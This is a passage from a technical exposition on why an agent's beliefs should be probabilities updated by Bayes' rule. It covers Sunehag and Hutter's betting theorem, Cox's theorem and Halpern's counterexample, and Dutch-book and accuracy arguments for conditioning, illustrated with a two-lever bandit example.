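Sunehag and Hutter turned the betting argument into a theorem about agents. A contract for an event with $m$ possible outcomes is a vector $x=(x_1,\dots,x_m)$, where $x_i$ is the reward, positive or negative, if outcome $i$ occurs. An agent that rejects a contract receives nothing. They describe the agent entirely by the set $Z$ of contracts it finds acceptable and the set of contracts it finds rejectable. A contract may be in both sets. They call the agent rational if it meets four conditions.

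| Condition | Requirement | Example on lever 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every contract is acceptable, rejectable or both. | The agent has a verdict on "gain 3 on a win, lose 2 on a loss". |
| Symmetry | A contract $x$ is acceptable exactly when $-x$ is rejectable. | If the agent would turn that contract down, it would accept "lose 3 on a win, gain 2 on a loss". |
| Combination | If $x$ and $y$ are acceptable, so is $\lambda x+\gamma y$ for any $\lambda,\gamma\ge 0$. | A contract that is acceptable for pennies is acceptable for thousands of pounds. |
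| Sure results | A contract that cannot lose is acceptable. A contract that loses in every case is not. | The agent does not accept "lose 0.2 either way". |

The theorem states that for any such agent there are probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$, adding up to 1, with

$$\Big\{x:\sum_i p_ix_i>0\Big\}\subseteq Z\subseteq\Big\{x:\sum_i p_ix_i\ge 0\Big\}.$$

There is only one assignment of probabilities under which the agent accepts every contract with a positive expected reward and none with a negative one. When the expected reward is zero, the conditions don't fully determine whether the agent accepts.

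The earlier Dutch book is a special case. Paying 0.6 for a unit bet on a win is the contract (0.4, −0.6), and paying 0.6 for a unit bet on a loss is (−0.6, 0.4). An agent that accepts both must, by combination, accept their sum, (−0.2, −0.2), which the last condition forbids.

With two outcomes, the proof can be drawn on a graph. Each contract is a point, with the reward for a win on the horizontal axis and the reward for a loss on the vertical axis. Contracts in the upper right quadrant are acceptable, and those inside the lower left quadrant are not. Because the agent accepts any positive multiple of an acceptable contract, $Z$ consists of rays from the origin.

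The lower right quarter contains contracts of the form $(1,-c)$, which gain 1 on a win and lose $c$ on a loss. If the agent accepts one of these, it also accepts every contract with a smaller $c$, because the difference between the two is a contract that never loses. So the agent accepts these contracts up to some threshold $c^*$. Above the threshold, the contract is not acceptable, so completeness and symmetry together make its mirror image, $(-1,c)$, acceptable. Below the threshold, the mirror image cannot be acceptable, because the agent could then combine it with slightly less than one unit of a contract $(1,-c')$, where $c'$ lies between $c$ and $c^*$, and lose in both cases.

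The border of $Z$ therefore runs through $(1,-c^*)$, the origin and $(-1,c^*)$, which is a straight line, and $Z$ fills one side of it. The vector at right angles to the border, pointing into $Z$ and scaled so that its entries add up to 1, is

$$(p_{\text{win}},\,p_{\text{loss}})=\left(\frac{c^*}{1+c^*},\ \frac{1}{1+c^*}\right).$$

After one win on lever 1, an agent that uses the mixture will risk up to 5/3 to gain 1, which gives a probability of 5/8. With more outcomes, the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about separating convex sets, guarantees that the border between the bets the agent accepts and those it rejects is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

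The same set of contracts yields conditional probabilities. Before any pull, someone offers the agent a bet on the second pull of lever 1 that is called off unless the first pull wins. The fair price of this bet is the probability of two wins divided by the probability of one, which is again 5/8. The agent would pay that price now, but the four conditions don't determine what it would pay after seeing the first pull win.

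### Actions and plans

So far the agent only watches. To let it act, Sunehag and Hutter attach a contract to each action. For example, the agent might choose between pulling lever 1 with contract $x$ and pulling lever 2 with contract $y$. They treat the levers as two separate events and count a preference for lever 1 as acceptance of a contract that pays $x_i-y_j$ when lever 1 gives outcome $i$ and lever 2 gives outcome $j$. The theorem then gives probabilities $p_i$ for lever 1 and $q_j$ for lever 2, and the agent prefers lever 1 when $\sum_i p_ix_i>\sum_j q_jy_j$.

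This removes much of the difficulty with Savage's acts, because a designer can change the rewards and offer the choice again. Suppose lever 1 gives a reward of 1 on a win, and lever 2 gives a fixed reward either way. The fixed reward that makes the agent indifferent between the levers is its probability of a win on lever 1. This requires no impossible consequences, because a designer can reward a losing pull as easily as a winning one. The definition also assumes that the agent cares only about reward. If both levers give the same fixed reward, the difference between their rewards is the zero contract, and the agent must be indifferent.

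For a sequence of decisions, Sunehag and Hutter let the agent choose once, at the start, among deterministic policies, which they call action trees. If the agent chooses between two levers twice, a contract assigns a reward to each of the sixteen complete histories, and the agent picks the tree with the highest expected total reward. The result is a probability for every sequence of future observations, given the history so far and the actions still to come.

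The four conditions do not guarantee that these probabilities form an input model, in which the probability of an observation cannot depend on later actions. Because each tree counts as a separate event, an agent can meet the conditions and still give the first pull of lever 1 a 1/2 chance of winning under the tree "lever 1 twice" and a 3/5 chance under "lever 1, then lever 2". We can exclude such agents by requiring indifference between two trees whenever a contract pays only on stretches of history that both trees allow. Few people would object to this requirement, but it expresses the causal belief that later pulls do not affect earlier payoffs, and an agent could lack that belief without being inconsistent.

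### Infinitely many environments

Sunehag and Hutter also apply the theorem with whole environments as the outcomes. A policy then corresponds to a contract that lists what the policy would earn in each environment. In the two-lever example with two pulls, "lever 2 twice" is the contract (1, 1), and "lever 1, then lever 2 after a loss" is (23/16, 11/16). A rational agent has a weight $w_\nu$ for each environment $\nu$ and picks the policy $\pi$ with the largest $\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$, where $V_\nu^\pi$ is what the policy earns in $\nu$. This is the rule for the Bayes-optimal policy. This version relies more on hypothetical contracts than the version with payoffs, since after two pulls nobody could settle a bet on whether the environment was A or B.

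Hutter's mixtures contain infinitely many environments, so each contract becomes an infinite list of payments. If the agent must judge only contracts whose payments shrink to zero along the list, its weights form a countably additive probability, but if it must judge every contract with bounded payments, the weights may be only finitely additive.

An agent that values each contract at the limit of its payments, whenever that limit exists, shows the difference. It pays 1 for a contract that pays 1 in every environment, but it also accepts a contract that loses it a large sum in each of the first million environments and pays nothing in the rest. It gives each single environment weight zero, although it gives all of them together weight 1. If contracts are bounded, this agent can satisfy all four conditions.

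Restricting the contracts to vanishing payments rules out that agent, but not a similar one that splits its confidence evenly between ordinary weights and the limit. This second agent makes the same decisions about these contracts as an agent with the ordinary weights alone. Countable additivity is easy to obtain here because the restriction excludes the contracts that would expose its failure.

The four conditions also need another condition for vanishing contracts. Without it, they permit an agent that would accept any loss in environment 1 to gain 1 in environment 2, any loss in environment 2 to gain 1 in environment 3, and so on. No weights describe this agent, because each environment would need infinitely more weight than the one before. A continuity condition excludes this agent by requiring that the limit of any convergent sequence of acceptable contracts also be acceptable.

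For bounded contracts, Sunehag and Hutter restore countable additivity with a requirement they call monotonicity. If a contract is changed to pay nothing in every environment after the first n, then for all large enough n the agent must make the same decision as for the full contract. Read literally, this is too strict. For example, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a contract that pays −1, 3, −3, 3, −3 and so on has an expected reward of zero. The shortened contracts have expected rewards of −1/2, 1/4, −1/8, 1/16 and so on, so the agent's decision alternates forever as n grows. Every agent with infinitely many positive weights faces some contract like this. The requirement still restores countable additivity if it applies only to contracts whose expected reward is not zero.

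Philosophers have tried to justify countable additivity with infinite Dutch books. If an agent's price for a bet on an infinite union of exclusive events exceeds the sum of its prices for the separate bets, a bookmaker can sell the agent the bet on the union, buy all the separate bets, and keep the difference. But Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, describes a series of bets on a fair coin, devised by Vann McGee, that guarantees a loss even for an agent with countably additive probabilities. The first bet loses 1 on heads and wins 3 on tails. The second loses 4 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and wins 12 if it comes on toss 2. The third loses 12 if the first tails comes on toss 2 and wins 32 if it comes on toss 3. Each bet has an expected gain of 1, but the whole series always loses 1. If the first toss is tails, the agent wins 3 and then loses 4. If the first tails comes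 later, the next bet's loss cancels the win, leaving the opening loss of 1, which is also the only loss if tails never comes.

Richard Pettigrew concluded that no argument of this kind can establish countable additivity. Lopez-Wild replies that McGee's stakes grow without limit. He points out, following lecture notes by the statistician David Freedman, that if the running total of an infinite series of bets must stay within a fixed bound, prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they are countably additive. His conclusion fits Sunehag and Hutter's result, since both make countable additivity depend on which infinite contracts are allowed.

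De Finetti and Savage both rejected countable additivity as a requirement because it forbids equal weights on infinitely many possibilities. Such weights are of little use in a Bayesian input model, because they would all be zero and Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight from zero. A designer who wants the agent to learn which environment it is in therefore has reason to choose positive weights that add up to 1, whether or not betting arguments can justify countable additivity.

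### Computability and time consistency

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits with a mixture over all programs that could produce it. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, plans against the corresponding mixture of environments. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), Sunehag and Hutter derive both from requirements on an agent's behaviour. The agent must guess which program is producing the sequence, and its reward depends on both its guess and the correct program. The conditions on contracts, which are bets, imply that the agent has weights over some set of alternatives.

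The principle of computability requires the agent to answer with a program that generates its prediction, so the alternatives are programs. The set-up already assumes that a program on a chosen reference machine produces the sequence, and the principle does not by itself show that the world is computable. Another principle, indifference, sets the initial weights by program length.

Time consistency requires the agent to update by conditioning, which called-off bets left open. If the first bit of the agent's preferred guess for the next few bits turns out to be right, and the rewards for the remaining bits have not changed, the agent must keep the rest of its guess. This must hold for every reward structure, so the relative weights of two continuations that are both still possible cannot change. If they did, some rewards would make the agent switch from one to the other. The agent therefore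 conditions on the new bit by dropping the continuations it rules out and scaling up the weights of the rest to sum to 1.

The same reasoning implies that, when the environments are deterministic, those consistent with each observation keep their relative weights. After a win on lever 1, the agent therefore prices a bet on another win at what it would have paid in advance for the same bet, called off if the first pull lost.

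Time consistency is a separate commitment that does not follow from sensible prices at each moment. An agent that priced a second win at 5/8 before the first pull, and at 1/2 after seeing it win, could have sensible prices both times. Philosophers have built sure-loss arguments for updating that use bets placed at different times, but those too assume something about the agent's plans.

### What the agent must agree to

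The combination condition makes value proportional to reward, but someone who would risk £1 to win £2 on a coin toss may sensibly refuse to risk £100,000 to win £200,000. The usual reply is to state the contracts in units of utility, but then someone has to measure the utility before the betting can start. The designer of an artificial agent can stipulate that utility is total reward, so the argument is much stronger for machines than for people.

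The weights still depend on that stipulation. Sunehag and Hutter show that an agent that maximises expected reward can also be described as maximising its expected share of the best achievable reward, with different weights. In the two-lever example, the best plans for two pulls earn 3/2 in A and 1 in B. Weighting reward by 1/2 in A and 1/2 in B therefore ranks all plans the same way as weighting the share by 3/5 in A and 2/5 in B.

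Combination also requires that two acceptable contracts be acceptable together. In Vineberg's example, a person with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might take either of two 2-dollar bets but not both. An agent that takes one bet at a time may never be offered two together. This is one reason why Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, do not require symmetry of the agents they call optimistic.

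Betting arguments depend most on the assumption that the agent gives a verdict on every contract. A cautious agent might buy a unit bet on a win for at most 0.4, sell one for at least 0.6, and otherwise decline. More generally, it accepts a contract only if the expected reward is at least zero for every chance of winning between 0.4 and 0.6. Any sum of such contracts passes the same test, so no bookmaker can guarantee the agent a loss, yet it has no single probability of a win. It violates the argument's assumptions only by declining both sides of some bets, which completeness and symmetry together forbid. The threat of a sure loss gives no reason to forbid this.

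Sunehag and Hutter concede in their introduction that an agent with one task may not need probabilities. In their example, someone who wants punctual delivery is choosing between two pizza companies with equal prices and equally good pizza. They need to know which company is on time more often, but not how often each one is.

In the two-lever example, with two pulls and total payoff as the goal, "pull lever 1, and switch to lever 2 after a loss" is the best plan for every weight on A from 5/12 to 3/4. A machine built for this task could contain only that rule, and its behaviour would be compatible with any predicted chance of winning the first pull from 11/24 to 5/8. If the designer also offers it either a single pull of lever 1 or a certain 0.55, its choice shows whether the weight is above or below 3/5. Each new contract can narrow the range, but only an unlimited supply reduces it to a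 point. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that must be ready for any reward structure, and has much less force for an agent whose task is fixed.

### Does a sure loss show that beliefs are irrational?

An agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. Alan Hájek also points out that for every Dutch book there is a "Czech book", the same bets with the sides reversed, which guarantees the agent a gain. An agent with prices of 0.6 and 0.6 could sell both bets for 1.2 and pay out only 1. Hájek's remedy is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with prices of 1/2 and 1/2 would then also sell both bets at 0.6, and would make the same sure gain without being open to the sure loss.

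Many defenders of betting arguments now treat the loss as a sign of inconsistency rather than as the problem itself, an interpretation they trace to Ramsey. He wrote that the choices of someone who broke the rules would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Together, the two bets at 0.6 guarantee a payment of 1, but the agent values them at 1.2 when they are offered separately. This argument is better than one that relies on the loss, but it still assumes that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts.

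Vineberg credits Brian Hedden with the subtler objection that the usual link between belief and price assumes part of what the betting argument is meant to prove. On the usual account, a belief of strength 0.6 makes 0.6 a fair price because the bet then has an expected gain of zero. But that calculation gives the event a weight of 0.6 and its opposite a weight of 0.4, and so assumes that the two degrees of belief add up to 1. Sunehag and Hutter avoid this circularity by starting from decisions about contracts and calling the probabilities implicit in them. As a result, their theorem describes what an agent does but not what it believes.

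Betting arguments have a separate problem with mathematical facts. Someone who does not know whether a theorem is true may reasonably be only half confident in it. But if it is true, they face a sure loss whenever they sell a bet that pays 1 on the theorem for less than 1. The problem is especially serious for a mixture over programs, since an agent with limited computing time often cannot know what a program will output. Avoiding every sure loss would then require unlimited computation, and an agent that assigns intermediate probabilities to possible outputs may be making the best use of the computation it has.

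Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, and later David Christensen, tried to make the betting argument independent of what anyone wants. Christensen claims only that a degree of belief justifies certain bets as fair, even if the believer doesn't want to make them. Vineberg objects that a belief can justify a bet only together with some way of valuing its payoff, so the defect might lie in that combination rather than in the belief alone. If she is right, an argument that degrees of belief must be probabilities whatever the agent values has to start with conditions on belief instead of bets.

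## Why should beliefs be probabilities updated by Bayes' rule?

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued that any sensible way of reasoning with degrees of plausibility must follow the rules of probability. His argument is based on how plausible statements are given the evidence, without reference to bets or preferences. It covers only an agent's beliefs at a single moment, so a separate argument is needed to show that the agent should use Bayes' rule to update its prior weights to posterior weights after an observation.

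### Cox's requirements

Let $b(X\mid E)$ be a real number for how plausible statement $X$ is on evidence $E$, with higher numbers for more plausible statements. Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, adopts two axioms. The plausibility of a statement determines the plausibility of its negation, and the plausibility of "X and Y" depends only on that of X and on that of Y once X is assumed. So there are two functions, $S$ and $F$, with

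$$b(\text{not }X\mid E)=S\big(b(X\mid E)\big),\qquad b(X\text{ and }Y\mid E)=F\big(b(X\mid E),\;b(Y\mid E\text{ and }X)\big).$$

Cox gives the example of a medieval traveller's claim that Noah's Ark is still visible on Mount Ararat. To believe it, we must first find it plausible that the traveller wrote from memory rather than imagination, and then, assuming that, find it plausible that the memory was accurate.

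The second axiom needs the clause "once X is assumed". Suppose X is "the first pull of lever 1 wins", which at the start is as plausible as "the first pull of lever 1 loses". If Y is the second statement, X and Y cannot both be true. If Y is the same statement as X, "X and Y" is as plausible as X. Y is equally plausible in both cases, so the separate plausibilities of X and Y can't determine that of "X and Y". Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, considers nine sets of quantities that the plausibility of the conjunction might depend on and rules out five. He admits that nothing compels the choice among the remaining four, and prefers Cox's because it is the simplest.

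Other requirements are more controversial. Because $b$ is a single number, any two statements can be compared in plausibility. The cautious bettor with a buying price of 0.4 and a selling price of 0.6 would deny this. $F$ must also be strictly increasing, so that "X and Y" becomes more plausible whenever one part does and the other stays the same. Without this requirement, $F$ could return the smaller of its two inputs, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade have described such a system that cannot be rescaled into probability.

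### How the sum and product rules follow

"X and (Y and Z)" is the same statement as "(X and Y) and Z", so both ways of computing its plausibility must agree:

$$F(x,F(y,z))=F(F(x,y),z).$$

Here $x$ is the plausibility of X, $y$ that of Y given X, and $z$ that of Z given both. For example, let X be "the environment is A", Y "the first pull of lever 1 wins" and Z "the second pull wins". Then $x = 1/2$, $y = 3/4$ and $z = 3/4$, and multiplying them gives 9/32 in either order.

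Multiplication is essentially the only possibility. Cox differentiates the equation, solves the result and finds a function $w$ with $w(F(x,y))=w(x)\,w(y)$. If the agent measures plausibility on the scale $w$, it obeys the product rule:

$$b(X\text{ and }Y\mid E)=b(X\mid E)\;b(Y\mid E\text{ and }X).$$

Setting Y equal to X shows that certainty has the value 1 on this scale.

Negating a statement twice restores it, so $S(S(x))=x$. A stronger constraint comes from computing the plausibility of "Y but not X" in two ways. If $y$ is now the plausibility of Y and $x$ that of "X and Y", the two results are the two sides of

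$$y\,S\!\left(\frac{x}{y}\right)=S(x)\,S\!\left(\frac{S(y)}{S(x)}\right).$$

On the left side, the agent first considers Y and then the negation of X given Y. On the right side, it first considers the negation of "X and Y" and then Y given that negation. Both sides give 1/8 for "the first pull wins, but the environment is not A". The solutions satisfy $x^r+S(x)^r=1$, and choosing $r=1$ gives the sum rule, under which the plausibilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

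Bayes' rule follows from the product rule. "X and Y" is the same statement as "Y and X", so the product rule gives two equal expressions for its plausibility. Dividing both by the plausibility of the evidence gives the formula for the posterior weights.

Choosing $r=1$ is a convention. An agent that reported the square of every probability would give A and B plausibilities of 1/4 each and still satisfy Cox's requirements, because taking square roots recovers the probabilities. The convention matters once the agent has to act. Weighted by probability, a 0.4 chance of winning 2 is worth 0.8 and a 0.6 chance of winning 1 is worth 0.6, but weighting by squared probability reverses the order, to 0.32 and 0.36. Cox's requirements don't involve payoffs, so they can't show that an agent should compute expected utility with probabilities rather than some rescaled version of them. Showing that still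 takes an argument from preferences or bets.

### Ortega's belief axioms

Ortega also presents probability as an extension of logic, by a shorter route. He starts with a three-valued truth function. Given evidence $E$, a statement is true if it holds in every outcome that $E$ allows, false if it holds in none, and uncertain otherwise. After one win on lever 1, for example, "at least one of two pulls wins" is true, "both pulls lose" is false, and "the second pull wins" is uncertain. He aims to replace "uncertain" with a number.

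Ortega's axiom B1 places all degrees of belief between 0 and 1. B2 and B3 give true statements the value 1 and false ones the value 0. B4 is the sum rule and B5 is the product rule, so Ortega assumes the two rules that Cox derives. Ortega motivates B5 by interpreting $b(X\mid E)$ as the fraction of $E$ that $X$ covers. Fractions obey the product rule, but this interpretation assumes a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes, and that measure is effectively already a probability.

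B2 and B3 also contain a small mistake. Taken literally, they conflict when the evidence is the empty event, because every statement is then both true and false. Cox avoids this by excluding self-contradictory evidence.

Cox's proof has a gap, but it can't affect the rest of Ortega's thesis, because Ortega assumes the two rules. However, B1 to B5 give a reader who doubts the rules little reason to accept them.

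### A counterexample with twelve outcomes

Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, constructs beliefs that satisfy both of Cox's axioms but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. He assigns weights to twelve outcomes in four groups of three. The table gives the weights within each group. Halpern multiplies those in the last three groups by 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁸ to keep the groups' weights far apart.

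| Group | Weights | First two, given all three | First, given the first two | First, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 5/11 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 11/19 | 5/11 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 11/19 | 3/11 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 5/19 | 3/5 | (3 − δ)/19 |

The agent's degree of belief in an outcome is normally that outcome's share of the total weight of the outcomes the evidence allows. But whenever the evidence allows all three outcomes in group 4, the agent shifts a tiny amount of weight, δ, from the first of them to the second.

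In each row, $F$ must turn the third and fourth columns into the last. We can use $F$ to combine 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in two ways. Combining the first two numbers first gives 5/19 (group 2), and combining that with 3/5 gives (3 − δ)/19 (group 4). Combining the last two first gives 3/11 (group 1), and combining 11/19 with that gives 3/19 (group 3). The results differ, so $F$ does not satisfy the equation from which Cox derives multiplication. Yet Halpern proves that a smooth $F$ fits all of the agent's beliefs and is strictly increasing for positive inputs, and $S(x)$ is $1-x$.

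Cox's reasoning applies only to three plausibilities that occur consecutively in a chain of statements. In Halpern's example, 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 never occur this way, so the reasoning fails and the two results need not agree.

A bookmaker could still exploit this agent. Its prices before any evidence imply that the first outcome in group 4 has (3 − δ)/5 of the combined probability of the first two, but it would pay 3/5 for the corresponding called-off bet. The betting argument therefore excludes beliefs here that Cox's axioms allow.

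### Repairing the theorem

In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern concedes that Cox had noticed the problem. Cox's 1946 paper explicitly assumes that the equation for $F$ holds for all numbers, whether or not they occur as plausibilities. With similar assumptions for the two equations for $S$, the theorem is correct even for finitely many outcomes. But it is hard to see why an agent should care how $F$ combines plausibilities it never assigns.

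Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof in 1994 using a density assumption, which says that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of events has plausibilities as close to them as we like. The assumption requires infinitely many events, so it excludes any lever problem with a fixed number of pulls. Nir Friedman conjectured that a single finite domain would be enough if no two different pairs of statement and evidence had the same intermediate plausibility, but this condition would forbid equal weights on A and B.

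Other repairs use more than a single domain. The agent could also hold beliefs about unlimited tosses of a fair coin, much as Savage's agent could use a spinner. Or $F$ and $S$ could be the same in every domain, so that chains missing from one domain occur in another. Van Horn defends the second approach, arguing that rules of reasoning are of little use if they change with each new subject. He adds that even a finite set of statements can have infinitely many plausibilities as the background information varies. If we know only that a point lies somewhere on the edge of a right triangle, the plausibility that it lies on the vertical side changes smoothly with the triangle's proportions. This is a good reply for anyone who wants a general logic of uncertainty, but it has less force for the designer of one machine that stores its beliefs to a fixed precision. Halpern points out that all these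 versions exclude beliefs with finitely many gradations.

Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, replace the density assumption with one about repeated experiments. If the theory applies to an experiment, it must also apply to two separate runs of that experiment, with $F$ combining the plausibilities of their results. Three runs can then supply the missing chain of 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, one number per run, which rules out Halpern's example. Another axiom requires the plausibilities of any growing sequence of events to rise to the plausibility of their union. This gives countable additivity, which Hutter's infinite mixtures need. However, the proof also uses this axiom to show that $F$ is continuous and strictly increasing. With finitely many outcomes, a growing sequence of events soon stops growing, so the axiom constrains $F$ very little.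 It would be safer to assume explicitly that $F$ is continuous and strictly increasing.

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, abandons $F$ and $S$ altogether, and does not even assume that plausibilities are numbers. He has four requirements:

- Logically equivalent statements are interchangeable.
- Defining a new symbol does not affect statements that don't use it.
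- Irrelevant information makes no difference.
- If X implies Y but Y does not imply X, then X is strictly less plausible.

Plausibilities therefore correspond to probabilities that are rational numbers. The probability of a statement is the fraction of truth assignments consistent with the evidence that make the statement true.

This conclusion is much stronger than Cox's, because it fixes the probabilities as well as the rules for combining them. It also makes the probabilities depend on how we describe the evidence. If the only symbols are "the first pull wins" and "the second pull wins", there are four equally weighted assignments, and the chance of a second win is 1/2 whether or not the first pull won, so the agent never learns from the results. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had explicitly rejected this uniform weighting.

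To recover the mixture, we need a richer description. One symbol stands for the environment, and each pull has two more symbols that act as coin flips. In A, a pull wins unless both of its symbols are false; in B, it wins only if both are true. For two pulls, the five symbols have 32 possible assignments. The first pull wins in 16 of them and both pulls win in 10, so the chance of a second win after a first is 10/16, or 5/8. Van Horn's theorem supports the arithmetic of a Bayesian input model, but only after someone has written the candidate environments and their chances into the evidence.

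### From conditional probability to later belief

Cox's rules, like the conditions on betting prices, allow an agent to assign probability 5/8 to a second win on lever 1 assuming a first win, but then assign it only 1/2 after the first win happens.

If an agent keeps the same function $b$ over time, it should respond to new evidence by looking up the new value of $b(X\mid E)$, because that value depends only on the statement and the evidence. But whether it must keep the same $b$ is the point in dispute. Sunehag and Hutter settle this by defining their "informed" decision maker, which has seen part of the sequence, as the original decision maker conditioned on what it has seen.

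### A planned update that loses money

The philosopher David Lewis gave a sure-loss argument for conditioning in a 1972 course handout, now available as *Why conditionalize?* (2010). Paul Teller first published the argument in 1973, crediting Lewis.

Suppose an agent will pull lever 1 twice. It now uses the mixture's probabilities, but it plans to price a bet on winning the second pull at 1/2 whatever happens on the first. The formula in Ortega's thesis that omits the history leads to this plan. A bookmaker who knows the plan offers three trades, each fair by the agent's prices at the time.

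| Trade | First pull loses | Win, then loss | Two wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any pull, the agent pays 10 for a bet that returns 16 on a second win, with a refund if the first pull loses | 0 | −10 | +6 |
| Before any pull, the agent pays 1 for a bet that returns 2 if the first pull wins | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| After a first win, the agent sells a bet that pays 16 on a second win, for 8 | 0 | +8 | −8 |
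| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The agent buys at 5/8 and sells at 1/2, and the small bet on the first pull spreads that loss across all outcomes. If the planned price were above 5/8, the bookmaker would take the other side of each trade. The argument also works if the agent refuses bets that are merely fair. If the bookmaker adds 0.3 to each trade in the agent's favor, the agent strictly prefers to make every trade and still loses. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) gives a general proof of this kind, in which the agent strictly prefers options that together leave it worse off in every case.

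An agent that plans to update by conditioning is safe from a guaranteed loss, because every trade it will consider fair, now or later, has an expected gain of zero under its initial probabilities.

The bookmaker has to know the agent's plan for updating to tell which side of the first bet to take. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that someone who chooses new probabilities only after learning the evidence, by whatever method, is not open to a sure loss. The argument counts against announcing a rule other than conditioning, but not against having no rule. This gap is minor for a machine, since its program is a rule fixed in advance.

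A more serious objection is that similar arguments also support absurd requirements. One such argument supports the Reflection principle, which requires a person's present probability for an event to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Suppose an agent prices a bet on lever 1 winning at 0.5, but knows that a fault will soon make it price the bet at 0.9, whatever it observes. A bookmaker can buy the bet from the agent now for 0.5 and sell it back later for 0.9, so the agent is sure to lose 0.4. The agent could avoid the loss by raising its price to 0.9 now, but doing so would be absurd. According to *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate good arguments of this type from bad ones, but the test is too demanding and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

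A designer can easily tell an update rule from a fault, because the designer chooses the rule and can change it, whereas a fault is something to predict and repair. A sure loss is a reason to change the rule only when the loss comes from the rule.

### Accuracy

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, in *Justifying Conditionalization* (2006), defend conditioning without appealing to bets. They measure a belief's accuracy by how close it is to the truth, and ask which plan for changing beliefs has the highest expected accuracy, calculated with the agent's current probabilities.

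Suppose an agent that gives a second win probability $q$ gets a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if the pull wins and $q^2$ if it loses. After a first win, its expected penalty, by the conditional probabilities it held at the start, is

$$\tfrac58(1-q)^2+\tfrac38q^2=\left(q-\tfrac58\right)^2+\tfrac{15}{64}.$$

The best plan is therefore to adopt 5/8, which has an expected penalty of 15/64, compared with 16/64 for staying at 1/2. After a first loss, the best value is 3/8, which has the same advantage over 1/2.

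Conditioning does better on average over the candidates, but not in every one. If the environment is B and the first pull wins, moving to 5/8 has an expected penalty of 21/64, which is higher than the penalty for staying at 1/2. The agent accepts this risk because a first win makes A three times as likely as B. An agent with a different prior would assess the same plan differently.

The result also depends on the penalty. With a penalty of $1-q$ for a win and $q$ for a loss, the best plan after a first win is to become certain of another. Greaves and Wallace prove that conditioning is the best plan for any strictly proper measure of accuracy, meaning one for which expected accuracy, calculated with any given probabilities, is higher for those probabilities than for any others. There is a good case for proper measures, because under any other measure some agents should abandon their probabilities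 without new evidence. But someone can accept that beliefs should be accurate without accepting that the measure of accuracy must be proper.

### Consistent plans

Time consistency leads to conditioning for plans of action, as it did in the derivation of Solomonoff induction. Suppose that after the first pull the agent can either pull lever 1 again or take a guaranteed payment of 0.55. Before the first pull, its best plan is to pull again after a win, which is worth 5/8, and to take the payment after a loss. If it then assigns probability 1/2 to a second win after winning the first, it will take the payment instead of pulling again. Under its initial probabilities, this change of plan lowers its expected payoff by 3/80, even without a bookmaker.

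Let $P$ be the agent's probabilities before an observation and $Q$ its probabilities afterwards. Suppose two plans differ only if the observation occurs, and let $d(s)$ be the first plan's utility minus the second's in outcome $s$. The agent prefers the first plan beforehand if $\sum_s P(s)\,d(s)$ is positive, and afterwards if $\sum_s Q(s)\,d(s)$ is positive, where both sums cover the outcomes consistent with the observation. If the two preferences must agree for every possible $d$, then $Q$ must be proportional to $P$ on those outcomes. Since $Q$ must also sum to 1 over them, it is $P$ conditioned on the observation.

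The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility at both times, that its utilities do not change, and that payoffs in branches that did not occur no longer affect its preferences. It also assumes that the agent has preferences for every $d$, so it requires unlimited contracts, as betting arguments do.

An agent can also be consistent by carrying out a policy chosen once. Ortega's designer chooses such a policy by solving for the best one under the mixture, so the machine need not have any later beliefs to justify. Only an agent that makes new decisions as it goes along, for instance because its task may change, needs an argument for updating.

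### What conditioning takes for granted

All three arguments for updating assume that the possible observations form a partition, so that exactly one of them occurs and the agent learns which. Suppose an assistant watches two pulls of lever 1 and then names one winning pull, choosing at random if both won. If the assistant names the first pull and the agent conditions on "the first pull won", the agent gives A a weight of 3/4. That is a mistake, because "the first pull won" and "the second pull won" can both be true, so they don't form a partition. The possible reports do, and conditioning on the report the agent received gives A a weight of 15/22, or about 0.68. In Ortega's interaction loop, the agent receives exactly one observation per cycle, so the assumption holds as long as the agent treats the signal itself as the observation. Treating the signal this way also handles a faulty display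 that sometimes shows a win after a loss.

Updating by Bayes' rule also requires the agent to remember its evidence, because conditioning raises the probability of that evidence to 1 and no later conditioning can lower it. An agent that might forget whether the first pull won needs either a reliable record or a different rule for that case.

Ortega stresses that nature selects the outcome before the reasoner measures it. The deterministic environments that serve as states in Ortega's version of Savage's theory meet this condition, but the agent's own future choices do not. Ortega later changes the framework for outcomes that the agent helps determine.

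Finally, the set of statements must stay the same. If a designer thinks of a third environment only after the first pull, the agent has no earlier conditional probability for it, and Bayes' rule can only move weight among the candidates already on the list.

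## Where do the separate hypotheses and their weights come from?

Where they succeed, the arguments from preferences, bets and plausibility give an agent one probability for each sequence of observations, given its actions. A Bayesian input model also has a list of environments and a weight for each. Together these determine the probabilities of the observations, but different lists and weights can give the same probabilities. Ortega calls the candidate environments and their weights a "conceptual explanation" that gives rise to a single model of behaviour. The axioms yield at most that single model, so they don't determine which explanation to use.

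### One set of predictions, many lists

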